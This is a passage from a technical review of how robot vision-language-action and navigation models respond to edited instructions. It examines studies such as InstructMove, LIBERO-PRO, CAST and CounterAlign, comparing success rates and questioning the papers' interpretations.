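π0.5 does about equally well when the instruction names another visible object. The differences of 2 and 5 points are no larger than the variation that Zhao and colleagues saw between repeated evaluations. An arm that ignored the instruction and went to one object per scene could not reach both targets, so its two reach rates could add up to at most 1.00. π0.5's add up to 1.46. (A run can come close to several objects, so this limit isn't strict. But the lift rates also add up to 1.01, which an arm that lifts one object per scene regardless of the instruction could not achieve.)

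When the instruction names an object that isn't there, π0.5 still lifts something in 66% of runs. Lifting is stronger evidence than reaching, because an arm moving over six objects will easily come close to one of them. The 66% isn't directly comparable with the 48% under the normal instruction, because runs with a valid target can end as soon as the arm lifts it, while runs without one always last the full time. The result for "object" is less clearly a fault, because any object fits that description.

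The same policy can pass the first test and fail the second because it uses the instruction to decide which object to pick up, but not whether to pick one up. The training data make this likely. The named object varies between demonstrations of similar scenes, so the model has to use the words to predict where the arm will go. But Zhao and colleagues kept only successful demonstrations, all of which contain a grasp. The model can therefore predict a grasp without using the instruction, and it has no training example in which staying still is correct. Agents in VLN-NF, the navigation test with missing objects, did have a NOT-FOUND action for this case.

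Naming a missing object may still affect what the arm does. Zhao and colleagues do not report which object it lifted in those runs, and it may have been the closest match. In a separate check with familiar objects, they found that in 15 of 18 runs where π0.5 failed to reach the named target, it lifted an object that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as colour or shape. When asked for a "yellow lemon", it went for a yellow lotion bottle, which shows that it responded to "yellow" but not to the whole phrase.

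Spatial phrases were harder for the models to follow. In scenes with two objects of the same kind, where the instruction identified the target only by its position relative to another object, such as "left of" it, π0.5 reached the correct object in 46% of runs, GR00T N1.7 in 50% and Motus in 51%. An arm choosing between the two objects at random would be correct about half the time.

### One placement described three ways

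Naming a different object also changes the wording of the instruction, so these tests need a paraphrase control. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) described one placement in three ways and kept the physical starting state the same. They tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's actions, so the size of the effect of wording may differ for VLAs.

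Combining 12 goals, 8 starting positions, 3 wordings and 3 models gave 864 runs. A scripted controller had already achieved the placements from those starting positions, so each was physically possible. The table shows one goal, with the instructions shortened.

| Wording | Instruction | Runs that achieved the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Place the mustard to the right of the raisin box | 19 of 24 |
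| Target first | Move the mustard so that the mustard is to the right of the box | 20 of 24 |
| Reference first | Move the mustard so that the box is to the left of the mustard | 2 of 24 |

The arms made this placement in 20 runs from the same starts, so the wording caused the failures. Across all goals, the arms succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often when the instruction described the relation from the target's side than when it described it from the reference object's side (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). The difference between the direct and target-first wordings was about 4 points and may be due to chance.

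The reference-first wording has the same meaning but is harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues separately tested how each policy's language model interpreted the instructions for ten of the goals. FLUX 3 Action's language model misinterpreted six of the ten reference-first instructions, reversing the relation each time. Cosmos3 Nano's language model interpreted all ten correctly from the text alone, yet Nano completed the mustard placement in none of eight runs with that wording, compared with all eight with the target-first wording. Some of its failures may come from combining the text with images, because adding images introduced errors on two of the ten instructions.

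Changing the object named in an instruction can therefore lower success through the wording alone, especially if the sentence structure changes too. But wording is a poor explanation for the failures on LIBERO-CF, where the arm usually still completed the familiar task.

Recording only the final arrangement can also mislead. Nano met the goal "cube behind the bowl" in seven of eight reference-first runs and none of the target-first runs. This difference may not reflect better instruction following, because in a run that Abbas and colleagues inspected, the arm had moved the bowl and left the cube where it was. The arm also undid some arrangements by continuing to move. A total of 383 runs reached a stable placement at some point, but only 191 ended with one. In 216 runs, the requested arrangement was already in place before the arm moved.

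### LIBERO-PRO's change of task

Paraphrases make much less difference on LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 runs per task. The models averaged between 82% and 99% on the original suites and scored about the same when the instructions were reworded.

In the benchmark's task change, the instruction asks for a different object or action, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle, and the success condition changes to match. All the objects and actions appear somewhere in the training data. OpenVLA and π0 completed none of these tasks, and π0.5 completed about 1%, or 22 of 2,000 runs. Its best result on any single task was 2 runs out of 50. (The published average for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal is 0.00, but the ten results behind it average 0.02.)

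Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements. In one example, a model asked to put salad dressing in a basket made the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". When a model behaves this way, a high success rate on paraphrased instructions is not evidence that it understands them.

But that example comes from LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT doesn't need an instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, removing the instruction reduced π0.5's success from 98% to 10%, so the text affects its behaviour there, though the model may use it only to select one of ten practised movements.

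The zeros may also have other causes. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects and kept the original instructions, OpenVLA again completed nothing, π0 almost nothing, and π0.5 between 8% and 38%, depending on the suite. An arm that can't pick up a familiar object from a new place may well fail with a newly named object even if it follows the instruction. The task change can also alter which objects are in the scene. It therefore combines several sources of difficulty, although *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which uses the same protocol, describes each type of change as isolating a different source.

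The zeros also should not be generalized to all current models. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, an online leaderboard, lists two models from April 2026 at 22.3% and 31.5% on the task change, with π0.5 still at 0.8%. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that some models can now succeed on this condition some of the time.

### Whether the arm lacks the skill

A robot that has practised with a bowl 50 times and never with a bottle may fail to fetch the bottle because it can't grip one. LIBERO-PRO can't rule this out, because it scores only completed tasks. Recording which object the arm reaches helps separate grip failures from failures to follow the instruction, since an arm with a poor grip can still reach the right object. In InstructMove, GR00T N1.7 reached the named object in 76% of runs with familiar categories but lifted it in only 17%. A success rate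 alone would suggest that the model rarely followed the instruction, when its main problem was the grasp.

Even reaching takes some skill, however, and an arm may never have practised moving to the bottle's position. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the familiar object from the scenes where the target had previously been a background object, while keeping the instructions the same.

| Model | Touched the named object: before / after removal | Completed the task: before / after removal |
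|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% / 31.9% | 1.1% / 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% / 92.7% | 34.4% / 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% / 68.5% | 24.4% / 54.4% |

π0.5 completed the same tasks more than twice as often once the familiar object was gone. It must therefore have had the skill in many of the runs it had failed. The result says less about language, because an arm that simply grasps whatever is left would also touch the named object more often. Running the reduced scenes with no instruction, or with an instruction to fetch something else, would have separated these explanations. And π0.5 still failed 46% of the tasks, some of them perhaps because it really did lack the skill.

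Objects with the same shape provide a more direct answer. The Coke, Sprite and Fanta cans all require the same grip, and the real arm chose the right one in 19 of 20 runs. It chose wrongly more often with mustard and Pringles, and completed only 5 of the 14 attempts in which it chose correctly, so both choice and grip were at fault. The clearest evidence against the skill objection comes from the three identical cups. When asked for the left or right cup, π0.5 went to the middle one in 15 of 20 runs and picked it up every time, so its grip was not the problem. It may have misunderstood "left" and "right" or acted from habit.

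Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less practised instructions: the left cup, the right cup, the plate and the basket. The table shows the total number of completed runs out of 40.

| Demonstrations of each | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

They acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the model lacks. With guidance and no demonstrations, all eight successes were on the plate. The arm still had no successes with the basket, perhaps because it had not learned that movement. It also still had none with the left and right cups, although it had practised gripping the identical middle cup 20 times. For those cups, the extra demonstrations must have taught something other than the grip, such as what "left" refers to, how to move to that side, or that the same scene can call for more than one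 action.

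## Where insensitivity comes from and what training changes

The main explanation for why agents ignore instructions is that they seldom need them in training. This fits a result from Fang and colleagues, whose robot arm completed far more of the less familiar requests after a second demonstration of each.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, express this in terms of information. Let $o$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the action, and $c$ a simple command that describes the action, such as "turn left". The information that the instruction adds about the action, beyond what the image already provides, satisfies

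$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\ \ge\ H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o),$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. If all fifty demonstrations at a fork turn left, there is no uncertainty to remove and the instruction adds nothing. If half turn right and the instruction always specifies the turn, it adds one bit. Fang and colleagues' three cups, with twenty demonstrations for the middle one and one for each of the others, come to about 0.53 bits, a third of what an even split would give.

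If the explanation is right, agents trained without instructions should do fairly well on the standard datasets, and training agents on several instructions for the same scene should make them follow edited instructions.

### Training with one input missing

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the first R2R agent with the images, the instruction or both replaced by zeros. Every version still received its previous action and the list of available moves. They trained each version with teacher forcing and again with student forcing, in which the agent makes its own moves and learns which move would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. The table gives success rates in percent, first for buildings from the training set and then for new buildings.

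| Inputs | Teacher forcing | Student forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1 / 19.6 | 38.6 / 21.8 |
| Images only | 21.2 / 16.6 | 30.6 / 13.3 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 13.9 |
| Neither | 18.5 / 17.1 | 4.1 / 3.2 |
| Random direction, then up to five steps forward | 15.9 / 16.3 | 15.9 / 16.3 |

With student forcing, the agent that never received an instruction succeeded about four-fifths as often as the full agent in familiar buildings. In new buildings it did worse than walking in a random direction. It had probably learned where routes from a particular spot tend to lead, which doesn't help in a building it has never seen. (Thomason and colleagues conclude that single-input agents beat the simple baselines on every benchmark, but in new R2R buildings that holds only with teacher forcing.)

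They also tested a task in which the agent is given a question about a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave and has to approach that object. Removing the question cut success from 77.7% to 35.6% in familiar rooms, a much larger loss than on R2R. The data explanation predicts this, because one kitchen can contain all three objects and the image doesn't show which one to approach.

As in Schumann and Riezler's masking study, these agents trained without the missing input, so the agent trained with all the inputs may not have taken the same shortcut.

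Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, found a different shortcut by removing the images from two stronger R2R agents. In new buildings, the Self-Monitoring agent succeeded in 39.7% of episodes without images and 40.5% with them. The Speaker-Follower agent did better without images (35.2% against 29.0%). Both agents still had the instruction and the navigation graph, and the graph often made the landmarks unnecessary. For example, an agent can follow "turn left at the couch" without seeing the couch if only one exit leads left.

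An agent trained on such routes has little reason to connect the word "couch" to anything in the images, so it may follow an edited turn correctly and ignore an edited landmark. VLN-BERT instead uses nouns and ignores turns. Both were trained on R2R, so predicting which words an agent will ignore requires considering its design as well as its training data.

Hu and colleagues provide further evidence that design matters. A single Self-Monitoring model that received both raw image features and a list of detected objects succeeded in 39.5% of episodes. They then trained three linked predictors together, one with image features, one with objects and one with neither, and averaged their outputs. Success rose to 51.9% on the same data. Some of that gain comes from averaging, because two copies of the ordinary visual agent combined this way reached 43.5%.

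### Longer and less direct routes

R2R's shortest-path routes create another shortcut, because an agent that works out the goal's location can go straight there without following the description. Room-for-Room (R4R) removes this shortcut by joining pairs of R2R routes and their instructions. The first route in each pair ends within 3 metres of the start of the second, according to *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020). The combined route may double back, so heading straight for the end no longer matches the instruction. Joining routes also produces a lot of data from the same buildings. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) reports that R4R has 233,613 training instructions.

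The joins in R4R are crude because the first instruction usually tells the agent to stop partway along the route, and no words describe any viewpoints added to link the two halves. But R4R still tests following the route separately from reaching the goal. In the 2020 study, agents with a module that handles one piece of the instruction at a time reached the goal less often but followed the instruction much better.

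RxR's designers included indirect routes from the start. They chose a sequence of up to five rooms, found the shortest way through those rooms in that order, and favoured routes that were long compared with the direct way to the goal. Ku and colleagues report that the resulting routes are on average 27.4% longer than the shortest path and that 44.5% of them are not shortest paths, which leaves more than half that are.

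Even training on indirect routes doesn't ensure that an agent learns to follow changes to the instruction. If every training route through a hallway takes the same detour, the agent can memorise the detour. It needs examples in which different instructions require different actions at the same place. R2R and RxR contain some, and most of Sun and colleagues' fork tests came from training routes, yet Uni-NaVid barely responded to which branch the instruction specified. Either such forks are too rare in training or something other than the data also matters.

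### Routes with a familiar shape

An agent can also learn a whole sequence of turns as a habit. *Follow the Beaten Path* (Baghaei, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos, 2025) describes each outdoor route by its turns and counts any stretch of forward moves as a single move, so a route might be forward, right, forward, right, forward, stop. Touchdown's roughly 9,300 routes follow only 85 such patterns, and most test routes have a pattern that also occurs in training.

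They retrained VELMA, with Llama 2 as its language model, on data that shared no patterns with the test set, and compared the results with training on equally large sets that did. Without shared patterns, task completion fell from 28.3% to 24.3% on Touchdown and from 50.2% to 43.0% on map2seq. For a version trained and tested without images, it fell from 17.5% to 2.3% on Touchdown.

For these first splits, the researchers ranked the patterns by frequency and assigned them alternately to training and test. The most common pattern was therefore always in training, and the test routes may have been harder than those in the comparison. A second experiment is fairer because it averages two splits, with the training and test patterns swapped, and puts all the test routes in an unfamiliar part of the city. In that experiment, completion fell from 18.0% to 10.6% on Touchdown and from 31.4% to 28.0%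 on map2seq. VELMA evidently relies on familiar patterns, more on Touchdown than on map2seq.

Baghaei and colleagues also gave VELMA instructions for a different route. On map2seq, it completed 39.1% of routes with the right instructions, 6.0% with instructions from another route with the same pattern of turns, and 1.9% with instructions from a route with a different pattern. The fall from 39.1% to 6.0% is the more important result here, because it shows that VELMA uses much more of the instruction than the pattern of turns. Baghaei and colleagues interpret the gap between 6.0% and 1.9% as evidence that the pattern matters, but an agent that follows every word would show the same gap, since instructions with the same turns will sometimes happen to fit the route.

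To fill the gaps, they generated 10,160 text-only training examples covering every pattern with up to seven turns. Completion rose from 36.8% to 39.3% on map2seq but fell from 23.2% to 22.6% on Touchdown, so more variety in the training routes, at least in this form, is not a dependable remedy. The examples also didn't pair the same real street corner with several instructions.

### Adding instructions for what the robot didn't do

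In CAST, Glossop and colleagues create such pairs from existing recordings, such as one of a robot that drove down a hallway and turned left at the end.

1. They divide the recording into segments and label each with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", calculated from the robot's movement.
2. They train a small policy to carry out these commands from the camera image.
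3. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes instructions that describe what the robot actually did.
4. At the boundary between two segments, the same model proposes something else the robot could have done there, such as following the wall on the right, and chooses the simple command that would begin it.
5. The small policy produces eight steps of movement for that command. These become the correct actions for the new instruction.

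The navigation VLA then trains on both the real and the invented behaviour, so the same image is paired with several instructions and different actions. The final dataset has 16,000 recordings with 65,000 descriptions of what the robots did, plus 86,000 invented stretches of movement. No robot drove the invented routes, so there are no images from along the way, and the model learns only how to begin them. Eleven people checked a sample of the labels and judged about 70% of the invented ones correct. A typical fault was a movement that would probably have hit something.

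Glossop and colleagues compared this VLA with an otherwise identical one trained only on the real behaviour. A real robot ran each of 27 instructions five times, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park.

| Type of instruction | With invented labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Go to a position relative to something | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
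| All | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 |

The paper gives the improvement as 27%, but these counts amount to 33 percentage points. The components did not match this improvement by themselves. When a vision-language model chose simple commands during the run and the small policy carried them out, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 runs.

However, the success counts don't show where the robot went in the failed runs. The VLA trained without invented labels tended to avoid obstacles, which conflicts with an instruction to drive up to a chair. Some of the gain may therefore come from the retrained VLA approaching objects more often. Each place had three target objects, so an agent that always drove to one of them at random would reach the right one in about 15 of 45 runs. The retrained VLA did better than that, with 24, but the rise from 7 to 24 overstates how much it improved at choosing the right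 object.

Four pairs of instructions differ only in whether they say "left" or "right", so each pair is close to a single-element edit. The table shows successes out of five for each word.

| Instruction | With invented labels: left / right | Without: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Move along the glass wall on the … | 4 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Move to the … of the chair | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Move to the … of the pole | 4 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
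| Move to the … of the pillar | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 |

On the first three pairs, the retrained VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 runs. A robot that picked a side at random and never crashed would average 15, so this is weak evidence that the VLA responded to the word. If the runs for both instructions started from the same place, the VLA without invented labels followed "left" and "right" perfectly at the pillar, which is odd because it appeared to ignore most instructions elsewhere.

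The experiment with a robot arm separates language from skill more clearly. Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 invented instructions with matching actions for Bridge, a set of 60,000 recordings, and tested six tasks with and without distractor objects on the table. Without distractors, the VLA trained with the invented instructions succeeded in 35 of 60 runs and the standard VLA in 32. With distractors, when the arm needed the instruction to choose among the objects, the first succeeded in 32 runs and the standard one in 19. (The paper's printed total for the first is 35, but its six rows add up to 32.) If the training had only improved grasping, the gain should have been about as large without distractors.

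In three of the tasks, the robot had to move the same mushroom to a plate, a pot or a cloth. With distractors, the standard VLA succeeded in 8 of 10 runs for the plate and in none for the pot or the cloth, so it seems to have tended to choose the plate regardless of the instruction. The retrained VLA succeeded in 4 runs for the plate, 8 for the pot and 2 for the cloth. These results are less one-sided, but the total of 14 out of 30 is not far above the 10 that an arm would get by always choosing the plate.

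CAST supports the data explanation, but the retrained VLA received more training examples as well as contrasting ones, and no control version received the same number of extra examples without the contrast. A smaller network, built without a pretrained vision-language model, partly fills this gap in the comparison. Trained on the CAST data, it succeeded in 44 of 135 navigation runs, compared with 23 for the larger VLA trained without invented labels and 68 for the larger VLA trained with them. The data and the pretrained model both seem to contribute.

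### Learning from instructions that don't fit

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates mismatches from existing demonstrations by pairing a recorded movement with another instruction from the dataset, or an instruction with another recorded movement. For example, the movement of an arm putting a bowl on a plate is a mistake when the instruction is to open the drawer. This method doesn't require anyone to work out the right actions for the new instruction.

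The mismatches train a model to judge whether an action fits an instruction in a given scene. Its output, combined with that of a second model that distinguishes recorded actions from the policy's own, serves as a reward $r$. With $D_{\text{rel}}$ for the first model's output, $D_{\text{adv}}$ for the second's and $w$ for the weight between them,

$$r=(1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}}+w\log D_{\text{rel}}.$$

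The policy, π0.5, learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses the reward to improve a policy from recorded data without new runs. Here, training gives each recorded action the weight $\exp(\beta[Q-V])$, where $Q$ estimates the total future reward after that action, $V$ is the usual value in that situation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The policy trains only on the original demonstrations with their original instructions, and the mismatches affect only these weights.

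The test was LIBERO-PRO, with 100 trials for each result. This table averages the published success rates over the four suites, in percent.

| Training of π0.5 | Objects look different | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.0 | 26.8 | 94.5 | 24.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without mismatches | 82.3 | 37.5 | 96.5 | 31.3 |
| CounterAlign | 81.0 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 41.0 |

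Reinforcement learning alone accounts for most of the gain when objects are moved, but for only 6.5 of the 16 points when the task and its instruction change. The full method adds nearly 10 more points, mostly on LIBERO-Goal (from 29% to 46%) and the suite of long tasks (from 14% to 29%). A large gain on LIBERO-Goal makes sense because its tasks share a layout, so a mismatched instruction describes something the arm could have done.

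But adding the mismatches as plain wrong answers raised success on different tasks only from 31.3% to 31.8%. Success reached 35.8% when Kondoh and colleagues also discouraged the judging model from becoming too certain, and 40.5% when they added pairs with both the instruction and the action replaced, which they treated as possibly right or wrong. Two instructions can share the same first movement, so a mismatched pair isn't always a mistake. With 100 trials per suite, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

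Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 completed about 1% of the changed tasks, but in the new study it completes 25% before any reinforcement learning. The training or test set-up must differ in some important way, so it is safer to compare results within the new study than to compare them with earlier results.

On a real robot, average success over four tasks rose from 48% to 63%. Those tests varied the objects' positions but not the instructions, so they don't show whether the robot follows an edited instruction any better. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with more varied demonstrations, the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose only from 3.93 to 4.03. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that the richer data had already provided much of the benefit. That would fit the data explanation, although CALVIN differs from LIBERO in many other ways.

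### What an improvement proves

A better score on edited instructions could mean that the agent has learned to use language, or only that it has learned the kind of edit in the test. For example, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues' model for scoring route descriptions became much better at detecting swapped directions after training on them, but that result doesn't show whether it would also notice a wrong landmark.

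CAST tested navigation in new surroundings but with familiar kinds of instruction. Gemini wrote the training labels in a structured format, and the test instructions ("Move along the white wall") closely resemble them. CAST included no paraphrase control, so its VLA might respond just as strongly to a rewording that shouldn't change its behaviour. CounterAlign was tested on less familiar edits, because LIBERO-PRO asks for tasks that the policy never practised in those scenes, while the mismatched instructions all came from the training set.

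CounterAlign is also the only one of the two with evidence on paraphrases, and success on reworded instructions didn't fall noticeably. On LIBERO-Goal, the most informative suite because π0.5 needs the instruction text there, it went from 95% to 94%. Responding more to changed tasks therefore didn't make the policy noticeably more fragile to rewording. A stricter test would change the task and then reword the new instruction.

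Neither study held out a whole type of edit, for example by training on changed objects and testing on a changed order of steps. Holding one out would be the best protection against agents learning the test's format.

Other training attempts suggest that contrast in the training data matters more than the amount of data. Extra ALFRED demonstrations didn't teach any model to walk back when told to, and retraining barely changed VLN-BERT's response to a left-right swap. In InstructMove, whose training scenes offered several feasible targets, π0.5 switched objects when the instruction named a different one. But it still grasped something when the named object was missing, a case its training never covered.

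The data explanation accounts for both of those results but is incomplete. Counterfactual Action Guidance made π0.5 follow new instructions more often without retraining the policy, so the model had already learned something about the instruction that its ordinary actions didn't fully reflect.
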